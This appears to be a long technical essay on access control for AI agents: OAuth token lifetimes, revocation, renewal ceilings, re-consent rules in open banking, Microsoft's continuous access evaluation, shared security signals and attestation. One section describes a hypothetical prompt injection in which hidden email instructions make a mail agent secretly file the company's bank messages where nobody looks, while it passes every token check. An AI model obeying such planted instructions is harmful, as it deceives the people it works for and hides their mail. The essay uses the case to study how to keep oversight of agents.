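Short lifetimes put no corresponding limit on the legitimate holder. An agent that makes one call a second to the mail server makes 86,400 calls a day for as long as the issuer keeps renewing its token.

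The agent can keep working for a while after someone ends its access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how a program can ask an issuer to cancel a token. Issuers that follow the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens, but are only recommended to be able to cancel access tokens. If an issuer can't cancel access tokens, an access token keeps working until it expires, even after its refresh token is cancelled. If the issuer cancels the refresh token just after a renewal, the mail agent has 15 minutes left, enough for 900 calls at one a second. If the cancellation comes at a random moment, the agent has time for 450 calls on average.

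| Access token lifetime | Most a thief can have | Thief's average | Most calls an agent can make after the issuer stops renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 300 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 900 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 3,600 |

Access tokens last one hour by default in Duende's software. For regulated or sensitive data, such as health records, the company advises 5 to 15 minutes, along with reference tokens. A reference token is a pointer to a record that the issuer keeps, so the mail server must check it with the issuer at each request. When the issuer deletes the record, the agent's next call fails and the 900 calls no longer get through. This adds traffic and makes the mail server depend on the issuer. At one call a second, the mail server would query the issuer 86,400 times a day, compared with the agent's 96 refreshes.

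### What fits into a few minutes

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) publishes yearly figures on how fast criminals move inside a network. Its main measure is breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. In 2025 the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, reports that the average was 65% faster than the year before, and that in one intrusion the attackers began taking data within four minutes.

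On these figures, a one-hour token would last about twice as long as the average breakout, while a 15-minute token would expire about halfway through it. The fastest intruder could have broken out 33 times in 15 minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intruders and may overstate their speed, but even if its figures are somewhat too fast, a token lifetime of minutes would slow an average attacker and hardly hinder a quick one.

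The comparison also makes the short token look more protective than it is. A thief who holds a token for the company's mail can start reading at once, without breaking out to another system. The case of data theft within four minutes is a closer parallel. At that pace he would have 11 of his 15 minutes left to continue, though a single intrusion can't show what is typical.

None of these figures measures an AI agent working on its own, and the rate of one call a second is an assumption. An agent that spends ten seconds writing each request would make 90 calls in the window, and ten copies sharing a token at one call a second each would make 9,000. The harm depends as much on the kind of call as on the number. Nine hundred requests to read one message each would expose 900 messages, but a single request to delete a folder could destroy more.

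### The same exchange as a chance to refuse

Those who favour refusing renewal reply that each refresh is also a chance for the issuer to say no.

The history of OAuth supports them. According to the guide *Short-lived tokens with Long-lived authorizations*, services using the first version of OAuth typically issued access tokens that lasted about a year or never expired. When a user removed an app from her account, the service was supposed to stop accepting that app's tokens as soon as possible, but some services found this hard. OAuth 2.0 adopted Yahoo's pairing of short-lived and long-lived tokens, partly to make removal easier. Lodderstedt likewise wrote in a draft of OAuth's threat model that a short access token lifetime matters to anyone who needs to revoke access promptly.

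Short lifetimes also let the issuer detect whether a program is still running. Duende's software can end a session after a period of inactivity, and it counts each refresh as activity. This works only if the access token expires sooner than the inactivity limit, because otherwise the program would not need to refresh in time. Short lifetimes therefore do more than protect against theft, because a program that stops refreshing loses its access. An agent that refreshes on a timer, however, keeps its session active.

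The dispute is therefore about whether anyone uses the opportunity. OAuth's rules leave this largely to the issuer. In January 2015, in the OAuth mailing list thread *RFC 7009 OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, Amit Gupta complained that the revocation standard did not settle whether an issuer should keep refresh tokens working indefinitely. Torsten Lodderstedt, who co-wrote the standard, replied that issuers handled expiry differently and that a separate document could give guidance.

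The security advice that Lodderstedt and colleagues published ten years later does address the point. Issuers must assess the risk before giving a program a refresh token at all, and refresh tokens should expire after a period without use, whose length the issuer chooses. An issuer may also revoke them when the user changes her password or logs out. Under these rules, after the first assessment, the issuer need not ask whether the company still wants the agent to read its mail, however many times the agent refreshes its access. People who want a fixed end date base their argument on this gap.

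The 2013 revocation standard does not fill this gap. The program that holds the token sends the revocation request, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an app, and the issuer refuses requests from any other program. This works well for a program that behaves correctly, but a malfunctioning or forgotten agent would have to send the request to revoke its own token. The user and the issuer can still end the grant by other means.

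### The holder who has stolen nothing

An agent that misbehaves passes every theft check, because it is the party that should hold the token.

Suppose somebody sends the company an email containing hidden instructions to the mail agent, and the agent follows them. From then on it files every message from the company's bank in a folder that nobody opens. Sorting mail is part of its job, so it needs no new permission. At the next refresh the agent proves its identity, has the right key and presents the latest refresh token. Rotation raises no alarm because nobody else has used the token. Flanagan suggests that issuers revoke tokens when a refresh comes from an unfamiliar device or location, but the agent is still on its usual server. The issuer therefore follows its own rules and renews the agent's access.

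The attacker in this example never touches a token, so the 15-minute limit does not apply to him. He needs the agent to keep its access, and the refresh exchange renews that access automatically. Attackers already get in this way. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 attackers injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations, though this figure covers all such tools, not only agents with refresh tokens.

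Lodderstedt and colleagues do account for legitimate programs that do more than they should. They advise issuers to limit each access token to particular servers and actions, and they require that a refresh token never exceed what the user approved. If the office manager let the agent only read, sort and draft, it can't send anything, whoever is instructing it. These limits restrict what the agent can do, but not how long it can keep doing it.

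The token's lifetime matters again once somebody notices, because it determines how soon a refusal takes effect. But that delay is a small part of the time the agent has access. If the office manager takes three weeks to notice that the bank's messages are missing, an agent with a 15-minute token will have renewed its access 2,016 times. Using that token instead of a one-hour token will shorten the episode by at most 45 minutes.

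## The view that renewal needs a fixed end date and a new consent

An agent that goes wrong unnoticed can keep renewing its access for weeks, because renewals don't need approval from the person who agreed to the access. People who favour fixed end dates want the issuer to stop renewing on a date that the holder cannot move, and to start again only if a person consents again. They accept automatic renewal before that date.

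### Sliding and absolute expiry

A sliding expiry moves forward at each use or renewal, while an absolute expiry, or ceiling, stays where the issuer set it at the time of the grant. Suppose the mail agent's refresh token lasts one hour from its last use, and the agent uses it every 15 minutes. The table shows when the token would expire with and without a 30-day ceiling.

| Time since the consent | End date with sliding expiry only | End date with a 30-day ceiling as well |
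|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 15 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 14 days | 14 days 1 hour | 14 days 1 hour |
| 29 days 23 hours 45 minutes | 30 days 45 minutes | 30 days |
| 30 days | 30 days 1 hour | The issuer refuses |
| 365 days | 365 days 1 hour | No access without a new consent |

With sliding expiry alone, the agent always has at least 45 minutes left before its token expires, even after a year. If an agent never stops refreshing, a one-hour refresh token lasts indefinitely, just as Microsoft's 90-day one does. With the ceiling, the agent can refresh 2,879 times and then has to stop, however active it is.

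Okta's *Managing Refresh Tokens with the exp Claim in OAuth 2.0*, a support page from a company that sells sign-in software, gives a smaller-scale example of the combination. A refresh token issued at 4:00 p.m. has an idle lifetime of 10 minutes and a maximum lifetime of 30. Using it at 4:10 moves its expiry to 4:20, and using it at 4:20 moves its expiry to 4:30. Using it again at 4:23 and 4:25 doesn't extend it past 4:30.

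The holder can't change a token's maximum lifetime, but the company that runs the issuer sometimes can. In Auth0, which also sells sign-in software, each refresh token currently keeps the maximum lifetime it had when the issuer created it, even if the company later changes the setting. Developers can still write code that overrides the maximum, including during a refresh, or switch it off so that the token lasts indefinitely.

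### Ceilings in Kerberos and Vault

Kerberos, a sign-on system from MIT's Project Athena, has capped renewal for decades. A user signs in once and receives a ticket, which her programs use to prove her identity to other machines. Neuman (2005), in *Kerberos V5*, explains why some tickets are renewable. A thief can use a long-lived ticket for a long time. Short-lived tickets avoid this, but a program that keeps fetching new ones needs constant access to the user's secret key, and losing the key is worse than losing a ticket. A program can exchange a renewable ticket for a new one without using the key.

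Each renewable Kerberos ticket has its own end time and a "renew-till" time that limits the whole series. Under the rule Neuman (1989) proposed in *Proposal for long-lived revocable tickets*, a message to the Kerberos mailing list, the server copies the renew-till time unchanged into each new ticket. It then sets the new ticket's end time to the earliest of three times: the renew-till time, the current time plus the old ticket's length, or the current time plus the length the program requested. In an example from Oracle, tickets last one hour and can be renewed for up to ten hours in total. A user who signs in at 9:00 can therefore keep renewing through the day, but a renewal at 18:30 gives her a ticket that ends at 19:00, not 19:30.

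The 1989 message also has every renewed ticket carry the time of the original sign-in. If someone reports a ticket stolen, the server puts that time on a list and refuses to renew any ticket from that sign-in. A file server can also reject an unexpired ticket if the original sign-in was too long ago. This lets the party that would bear the loss decide how old a sign-in it will accept. Nine years later, Rivest argued that this party should make the same kind of decision about certificates.

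HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords and keys for other programs, limits how long a token can last but also provides a way around the limit. HashiCorp's *Tokens* gives a default maximum of 32 days from a token's creation, however often it is renewed. This can surprise users. In a thread on the company's forum, *Help! Why do tokens always expire at 32 days even when renewed*, a user whose software renewed its token on time reported that the token still expired every 32 days, with more than 90 hours apparently left. A reply explained that Vault does this by design.

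Vault recalculates the 32-day maximum from the current settings at each renewal, so an administrator who raises the limit also extends existing tokens. To fix the end date, the company has to give the token an explicit maximum, which overrides every other setting.

HashiCorp also offers periodic tokens for cases where a fixed end would do harm, such as a long-running service that has to keep its database connections open. A periodic token might last two hours, and each renewal resets it to two hours. It stays valid while the service keeps renewing it and expires soon after the service shuts down. HashiCorp justifies this by treating regular renewal as a sign that the system is still running. Gray and Cheriton designed leases to give the same protection against crashed holders. A company that also wants an end date can set an explicit maximum lifetime, after which Vault revokes the token.

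Neither system requires anyone to approve continued access. When a Kerberos ticket reaches its renew-till time, the user signs in again, which proves that she is there and knows her password. A program that holds its own key can sign in again without a person's help. HashiCorp likewise advises a program whose token has reached its maximum lifetime to authenticate again and get a new one. If the mail agent can do that, a 32-day ceiling makes it log in about 11 times a year without ending its access. A ceiling limits the grant only if getting new access afterwards requires something the holder doesn't have, and people who hold this view propose a person's consent.

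### The case for letting active users stay

Auth0's *Achieving a Seamless User Experience with Refresh Token Inactivity Lifetimes* makes a good argument for sliding expiry. Its example is a media company whose website holds subscribers' payment details. The company doesn't want sessions to last forever, but subscribers who have to sign in on a fixed schedule may give up before reaching an article or a purchase. With a 14-day inactivity limit, a subscriber who reads the site every week signs in only once, while one who stops visiting loses access two weeks after the last visit.

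In this case, sliding expiry does end unwanted access without anyone having to act. A person's visits are fair evidence that she still wants to use the service, and when they stop, the access stops too. They are also better evidence than approval on a consent page, because they reflect what she does over months.

The argument depends on the program refreshing its token only when a person is using the program. Auth0 extends the end date whenever the program exchanges the token, whether or not a person prompted the exchange. The mail agent refreshes its token even at three in the morning on a public holiday. This is evidence that a server is running and a timer works, but the office manager may have forgotten the agent a year ago.

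Auth0 recommends ceilings on renewal mainly according to how easily a program leaks its tokens. In 2020 it advised them for apps that run in a web page and set its defaults for phone apps with security in mind. For programs that can keep a secret, including those that talk only to other machines, it set defaults for convenience. These choices made sense as a defence against theft, but they gave the most lenient defaults to unattended programs, whose activity is the weakest evidence of what anyone wants.

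The two limits can also be used together. Auth0 suggests an inactivity limit of 14 days and a ceiling of 365 days, so that a regular visitor signs in once a year. With these settings, the inactivity limit would have no effect on the mail agent unless the agent crashed, and the office manager would decide once a year whether to renew its access.

### What a ceiling costs and what it ends

If renewal has a fixed end date, a forgotten mail agent stops on that date. How soon it stops depends on how often the company is willing to give new consent. The averages below assume the company is equally likely to stop wanting the agent at any point between two consents.

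| Ceiling | New consents a year, one program | New consents a year, 40 programs | Longest unwanted access | Average unwanted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 52 | 2,086 | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 12 | 487 | 30 days | 15 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 162 | 90 days | 45 days |
| 365 days | 1 | 40 | 365 days | 6 months |

A 30-day ceiling stops access more slowly than refusing a renewal does, but a company can use both, because the issuer can still refuse before the 30 days are up.

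A fixed end date also limits how long a stolen refresh token is useful. When refresh tokens are rotated, Auth0 applies the absolute lifetime to the whole family of tokens descended from one sign-in, so a thief who keeps exchanging them loses the ability to renew on the same date as the legitimate holder.

A fixed end date and a new consent do less against an agent that misbehaves while people still think they want it. Suppose the mail agent is hiding the bank's messages on an attacker's instructions. When the 30 days are up, the office manager gets a consent page for a program that seems to sort her mail well. She has no reason to refuse, and if she approves, the attacker gets another 30 days. A new consent helps here only if she has learned something since the last one or the page shows her what the agent has been doing. She also has to read the page, which the evidence on habitual approval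 gives little reason to expect.

Practitioners' most common objection is that a fixed end date is unrelated to the work, so it ends access people still want as well as access they don't. For example, an agent might stop halfway through answering a week's mail because 30 days have passed.

### Telling the program when consent ends

Watson's IETF draft addresses the interruptions that occur when a program's access ends without warning. The 2012 OAuth standard provides a field for the issuer to tell a program how long an access token lasts, but none for how long the refresh token lasts or when the user's permission ends. So a program may not detect that its access has ended until a refresh fails. Watson suggests that fear of such interruptions may have discouraged services from letting users set time limits.

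The draft separates two limits that people often confuse. One is the refresh token timeout, the longest a program may hold a refresh token without exchanging it. The issuer sets it for its own housekeeping and security, since very old tokens that are still valid make it harder to change the keys behind its tokens. The other is the end of the user's authorization, which the user may set because the data is sensitive or because she isn't sure how long she'll use the program. The issuer may also impose one.

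The issuer needs both an inactivity timeout and a fixed end to the authorization. With only the timeout, an active program would keep its access forever. If the issuer set only an end date, such as one year after consent, a token left in an old backup would work until that date, even if the program had never used it.

The issuer sends the program two limits, both in seconds. `refresh_token_timeout` is how long the program may wait before its next exchange, and `authorization_expires_in` is how long the user's permission has left. In Watson's example, the service requires an exchange at least every seven days, and the user has granted ten days of access.

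| Day | What the program does | Timeout the issuer reports | Authorization the issuer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives its first refresh token | 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 | Refreshes | 7 days | 8 days |
| 7 | Refreshes | 3 days | 3 days |

Each refresh restarts the timeout but does not extend the user's authorization. On day 7 the timeout would normally reset to seven days, but the draft does not allow a refresh token to outlast the authorization, so the issuer sets it to the three days remaining. If the program had held its first token until day 8, the issuer would have refused it, although the user's permission still had two days to run. The draft sets the same limit on access tokens. An issuer could let a token outlast the authorization and check both dates each time, but Watson considers that a dangerous source of bugs, since one missed check would give a program data after the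 permission had ended.

Watson suggests that the issuer provide a page where users can extend their own grants. The program then gets the later expiry date at its next refresh. If the token has already expired by then, the issuer must not accept it, even if the user has renewed in the meantime, and the program has to start again with a new consent.

Different permissions can have different end dates. If the office manager let the agent read mail for a year and write drafts for 30 days, Watson's draft recommends that the issuer report the 30-day period. The program may then ask her sooner than it needs to, and Watson accepts that.

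The draft doesn't require an issuer to limit how long an authorization lasts. An issuer can report a timeout and leave out the authorization's end, which signals that the permission is indefinite. It can also report an arbitrarily long duration, such as Watson's example of ten years. The issuer sends any end date to the program, which benefits from continued access. This helps avoid interruptions, but the user learns the date only if the program or the issuer shows it to her.

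The document is still changing. The first version, *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Consent Expiration* (Watson, 2025), appeared in June 2025, and later versions replaced "consent" in the title with "authorization". The OAuth working group has since adopted the document, which Watson intends as informational, meaning that the IETF would publish it without making it a standard. The working group's fourth and latest version, numbered 03 and dated 6 July 2026, adds a way to look up a refresh token's remaining time without exchanging the token. The lookup must not restart the timeout, so checking a token doesn't delay its expiry.

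### Access while the user is away

Programs that work in the background need offline access, which is permission to keep using an account when its owner isn't signed in. In OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard built on OAuth, a program asks for it by adding `offline_access` to the permissions it requests. On Microsoft's consent page, this appears as a request to maintain access to data. The user considers the request for a few seconds, and the connection may keep working for years after she has stopped thinking about it.

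The theft of tokens from Salesloft in 2025 affected many such connections at once. Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites and connect to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for each connection. Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott.

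Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the intruders used the stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. They searched the data for passwords and for keys to other systems. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 Salesloft customers were affected. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known data theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every access and refresh token that Drift held for Salesforce.

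Larsen and colleagues do not give the age of the customers' grants, so it is unclear how many a ceiling would have ended. However, if the intruders copied the tokens by the end of June, at least 39 days passed before they first used them, and a 30-day ceiling would have ended every grant they had copied. Customers who still used the chatbot would have consented again, and Salesloft would have stored their new tokens. If the intruders still had access, they could have copied those too, and the ceiling would have protected mainly the companies that had connected Drift but no longer used it.

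The revocation of 20 August also forced customers to decide again about a connection that most had probably stopped thinking about. But Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft's notice that day mentioned only a security issue in Drift, not stolen tokens, and urged customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Until Google's public warning on 26 August, customers who followed the notice were giving new consent without being told about the theft, the most important fact for that decision.

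### Ninety days in open banking

Open banking gives the best evidence of what happens when the law requires people to renew access. In open banking, a customer lets a company other than her bank, such as the maker of a budgeting app, read her account. Under the rules that followed the EU's second Payment Services Directive, she had to prove her identity to the bank with at least two security credentials when she connected the app, and again every 90 days. If she did nothing, the app lost access to her account. Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, said the purpose was to make sure that consumers actively re-engage with the company that holds the access.

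Many customers did not complete the renewal. Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re authentication requirement* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, cited a trade association whose members lost 20 to 40% of customers at the 90-day mark. *Explaining changes to the 90 day rule for open banking access* (Wilson, 2022) gives a higher figure, with many businesses reporting that, on average, more than half their users abandoned the service when asked to authenticate again. Wilson works for TrueLayer, another company that connects apps to banks, and both TrueLayer and the trade association's members had an interest in ending the rule.

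Losses of this size compound, and the table shows the share of customers who would still be connected after a year if the same share left at every request. Real losses would probably slow, since the least interested customers would leave first.

| Renewal due every | Requests in a year | 20% leave each time | 40% leave each time | 50% leave each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4 | 41% remain | 13% remain | 6% remain |
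| 180 days | 2 | 64% remain | 36% remain | 25% remain |
| 1 year | 1 | 80% remain | 60% remain | 50% remain |

The EU kept the bank's check but lengthened the interval to 180 days from July 2023. The UK instead replaced the repeated bank check. Duncan (2021) reports that the FCA, in a policy statement of 29 November 2021, accepted that the 90-day rule was onerous and caused high drop-out rates. The law firm Sidley's *Banking and Financial Services Update* (2021) describes the replacement. The customer authenticates with her bank only when she first connects an app. After that, the app's provider must ask her every 90 days to reconfirm her consent.

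Plaid had complained that the old rule conflated authentication and authorisation. A bank login proves who the customer is, but the 90-day check was supposed to establish whether she still wanted the app to see her account. The UK rule separates the two much as Watson's draft does, but enforcement works differently. In Watson's scheme, the issuer refuses to renew once the user's authorisation has ended. According to Yapily's *Everything you need to know about 90-day reauthentication changes*, UK banks have to issue long-lived tokens with no expiry date, and the customer answers yes or no to the provider. If she doesn't answer, the provider has to stop asking the bank for her data, even though its token still works.

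The provider therefore asks customers to renew its own access and acts on their answer. The industry wanted this arrangement. Plaid argued that banks should not control whether customers keep using an app, because a bank might compete with the app or give customers a worse experience. The complaint is fair, since banks can lose business to the apps they admit. But the provider has at least as strong an interest in customers agreeing to renew, and it writes the question.

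### One year in the United States

The US rule sets a longer period. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their accounts, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finished its rules for that right in October 2024. Under them, a company that a consumer authorizes may collect her data for at most one year before it needs a new authorization. If she doesn't give one, the company must stop collecting, and it may keep using the data it already has only where the service she asked for still needs it.

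The one-year limit is in the federal code, but the CFPB cannot currently enforce it. A federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing the rules, finding that they probably exceeded its authority (Mondaq, *Open Banking Regulation In 2026*). The appeals court has paused the case while the CFPB rewrites them. The CFPB has since sent its proposal for White House review without making the contents public, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review*. Ward (2026), in *What Nonbank Lenders Should Watch In 'Open Banking' Redo*, still called the rewrite forthcoming on 1 September 2026. The public argument has mostly been about whether banks may charge fees for the data, and it is uncertain whether the one-year limit will survive.

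### Whether the people who dropped off wanted to stay

A customer who doesn't renew may no longer want the app, or may have given up at the bank's login page. A 90-day rule works as intended in the first case and does harm in the second, but drop-off figures include both. The rule is meant to stop a budgeting app from reading a user's account in June when she last opened the app in January, though the app's maker would count her as a lost customer.

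When the argument began, there was no research that could separate the cases. OBIE's *90 days impact*, a 2019 analysis by the body that ran the UK's open banking standards, concedes that there was no specific customer research on the friction of renewing every 90 days. It relied instead on evidence that extra steps make people abandon online processes in general. That evidence supports the view that some wanted access was lost, but it doesn't show how much.

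The same body's *Improving Customer Journeys* adds a reason to think the loss was real. Many banks offered a short renewal, but OBIE found that some providers were sending customers through the whole consent process again every 90 days, and it expected renewal rates to rise if they stopped. Customers who would have renewed on the short route but dropped out on the long one had not decided against the app, so part of the 20 to 40% was a result of how providers built the page. Wilson also says the rule drove away highly engaged users, who are unlikely to have forgotten they had the app.

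Reconnections would be a better measure. A customer who wanted the access will notice that her balances have stopped updating and can connect the app again, while nobody notices when unwanted access ends. The share of dropped customers who reconnect within a month or so would therefore give a minimum for how much wanted access the rule interrupted, since some people who wanted the app would decide it wasn't worth another login. None of the published drop-off figures separates out these returns.

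This difference in what people notice is also the best argument for ceilings in general. When a ceiling wrongly ends access, somebody complains and the company restores it, but a sliding expiry that wrongly continues access may draw no complaint until something like the Salesloft theft. The argument is weaker for a background agent, whose owner may not discover for days that it has stopped answering the mail. A provider could warn the owner before the end date, as Watson suggests, and then wanted access would end by accident much less often.

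Lower drop-off under the UK's yes-or-no question would not show whether customers meant to consent either. An easier question keeps customers who wanted the app but were tired of bank logins. It also keeps customers who press yes just to get past the screen, and the app goes on reading their accounts for another 90 days.

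## The view that each renewal should depend on a fresh check by machine

A fixed end date applies whether or not anything has changed, and the person shown a consent page may be tired of being asked. Some engineers would therefore use neither for everyday renewal. They would let the mail agent renew its token 96 times a day with nobody present, as long as each renewal depends on a current check that could fail. If the company closes the office manager's account at noon, the 12:15 renewal should fail even if nobody has thought about the agent.

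### Rights that last only while a test holds

Park and Sandhu give a general form of this idea in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004). They describe traditional access control as a table of who may do what to which resource. A right in the table exists whether or not anyone is using it, and it allows repeated access until somebody explicitly revokes it. In usage control, their alternative, the system determines whether the right exists when someone tries to use it, and can check again during use.

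The system can apply three kinds of test:

- Authorizations compare attributes of the user and the resource with a rule, such as whether a doctor's specialty matches that of a patient's record.
- Obligations are things that somebody must do, such as accepting a licence or keeping an advertisement open.
- Conditions are facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack.

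Each can run before access begins or while it continues. Park and Sandhu write the two cases for authorizations as follows, where *s* is the user, *o* the resource, *r* the right and ATT the attributes:

allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

A user must pass the test beforehand (preA) to get access, but passing does not guarantee access, because other rules may apply too. Failing the ongoing test (onA) is enough by itself to stop access. For example, if the ongoing test for the mail agent is that the office manager's account is open, closing the account ends the agent's access, even if whoever closed it has never heard of the agent.

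Attributes can also change as people use a resource. In one example, only ten people may use a resource at once. When an eleventh arrives, the system admits them and ends the session of whoever has been idle longest.

Park and Sandhu wrote that systems rarely checked authorization during use. They left open how often a system should check, and noted that decisions based on attributes need a trusted and timely source for the attribute values. An issuer that tests its policy at each renewal is running an ongoing check, once per token lifetime.

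### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, works this way by default. Its access tokens last an hour, and at each refresh it can refuse to issue a new one, for example because an administrator has disabled the account. Microsoft warns that a deleted account can therefore keep its access to Azure DevOps, the company's service for software developers, for up to an hour. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its products less pleasant to use and less reliable without eliminating the risk.

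Its answer was continuous access evaluation. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), Microsoft released a preview in October 2020 and the finished feature in January 2022. Entra now tells services such as Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, when something important happens to a user, and the service applies the news to tokens that have not expired. Five events count:

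- Somebody deletes or disables the user's account.
- Somebody changes or resets the user's password.
- The user's account gains multifactor authentication.
- An administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens.
- Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk.

If an administrator revokes the refresh tokens, the sequence runs like this:

1. A mail program has already sent its refresh token to Entra and received an access token.
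2. The administrator revokes the user's refresh tokens, and Entra sends the mail service an event.
3. The program presents its access token, which is still in date. The mail service checks the token and looks for events about that user.
4. The mail service finds the event, rejects the request and returns a claims challenge, a message that the program needs a new token.
5. The program ignores its stored access token and sends the refresh token and the challenge to Entra.
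6. Entra evaluates all its conditions again and, in this case, requires the user to sign in.

Microsoft aims for an almost immediate response but warns that events may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Network location rules apply at once, because the service keeps a copy of them and can check it against the address of each request.

Since the service can now reject a token early, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. Microsoft first announced a 24-hour limit and argued that revocation should depend on risk and policy, "not an arbitrary timeframe". Longer tokens also make programs more stable, because they need to reach the issuer less often. A mail agent with 28-hour tokens would renew about 313 times a year, compared with 35,040 times for the agent with 15-minute tokens.

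For the five events, the two agents lose access equally fast, within 15 minutes at worst. The 28-hour agent loses access more slowly when the reason for ending it is something else. Changes to group membership and access policies can take up to a day to reach the mail service, although Microsoft has cut this to two hours for some policy updates. A program with an ordinary one-hour token returns to Entra every hour, so the new rule would probably apply to it sooner. For urgent cases, Microsoft advises administrators to revoke the user's sessions by hand. Guest accounts, which companies often give to outsiders, get no continuous evaluation.

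Practitioners disagree about the long tokens. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good, and accepts Microsoft's reasoning only if the applications are capable enough. Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, replies that only programs that can handle the challenge get long tokens. Other programs stay on one-hour tokens, which an issuer can stop only at the next refresh, and she calls that the weaker arrangement. Her reply is convincing when Entra detects and delivers an event. If the event never arrives, the service has nothing to act on and the agent can keep its token for the rest of the 28 hours.

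### Signals between companies

Entra and Exchange belong to one company, but the mail agent might also have access to a customer database that another company runs. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* explains that services relying on another company's sign-in had no way to receive security information after the first login, even though sessions often last days or weeks.

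The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published final versions of three specifications for this in 2025. Tulshibagwale (2025), who co-wrote one of them, says in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications* that they took more than six years and involved tens of companies.

The Shared Signals Framework specifies how a transmitter, such as the company's sign-in service, sends security event tokens to a receiver, such as the database firm. These tokens are messages in a standard format and do not themselves grant access. The two sides first agree on which kinds of event to send, about whom, and how, and they can check that delivery works. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), on which Microsoft based its feature, defines the events, which include the end of a session, a change in the information inside a token, a changed credential,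 and a device that no longer meets the company's rules. A companion specification covers changes to the security of accounts. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025) write in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* that users can be "human or robotic", so an event could concern the mail agent's own session.

If an administrator ends that session at the company's sign-in service, the service sends an event, and the database firm can cut off the agent before its token expires. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that claim to work together, with use cases for ended sessions, changed credentials and non-compliant devices. Products need not support all three, and the profile leaves the response to the receiver, which may or may not reduce access. A company therefore has to find out which events its suppliers will act on.

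The signals also depend on somebody detecting the problem. In the Salesloft theft, a stream of signals could have warned customers' systems sooner than a notice did, but only after Salesloft or Salesforce had discovered the intruders. Verifying that the stream works doesn't solve this, because a working stream carries no events whether all is well or nobody has noticed a problem.

A service can instead require recent evidence that a credential is still valid. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol from ChainIT, is based on the point that a signature and an end date show only that the issuer created a credential, that nobody has altered it and that it is in date. Whoever relies on it needs a live status check, or a signed status report that is recent enough, to know that it is still valid. The protocol calls for this when a session starts or renews, when someone proposes a payment, when a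 person approves a step, at scheduled reviews, and when a source changes, such as an update to a sanctions list. Each piece of evidence has its own maximum age, which depends partly on the risk of the transaction, much as Rivest proposed for certificates. If a source stops reporting, the check eventually fails, whereas under event delivery access continues.

### Attestation as a condition of renewal

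All five of Microsoft's events concern a user's account, while attestation supplies evidence about the program. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs identities that they can prove to each other. SPIRE, which implements it, has a central server and a helper program on each machine.

1. An administrator records on the server which identity a program should have, which machines it may run on, and how to recognise it. The recognisable properties might be the system account it runs under, the location of its file or the packaged image it started from.
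2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. When a program asks for its identity, the helper inspects it through the operating system and compares what it finds with the administrator's entries.
4. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate. The helper obtains a replacement before that one expires.

The helper checks properties that identify the program, not its behavior. It keeps replacing certificates as long as the administrator's entry remains, so a new certificate does not in itself mean that the program has been inspected again. To cut the program off, the administrator removes the entry and waits for the last certificate to expire. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) gives the typical lifetime as one hour and counts that whole hour as time when an unwanted program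 can still act.

NHI Mgmt Group, which writes about the identities of programs and AI agents, holds that SPIFFE identities "prove what the agent is now", not what it was when the session began. That is fair to the extent that a certificate issued this hour is better evidence than a password set last year. Deochake is more careful in describing a related technique, in which a processor attests to the code inside a protected area of memory. He says this attestation happens at one moment and proves what code the machine loaded, not that the code still has permission to run.

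*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that requires an AI agent to keep passing attestation to retain access. Secure hardware holds the agent's key. Before a service issues the first token, it verifies an attestation of that key, a human approver's signature, and a mandate, which sets out the services and actions the agent may use and when its authority ends. The credential ends if the agent later fails attestation, the mandate expires, an administrator revokes the credential, the company's sign-in service revokes the session, or the chain of records of the agent's actions is broken. An agent may pass a narrower task to another agent only if its mandate allows this, and the second agent's mandate cannot last longer than the first agent's.

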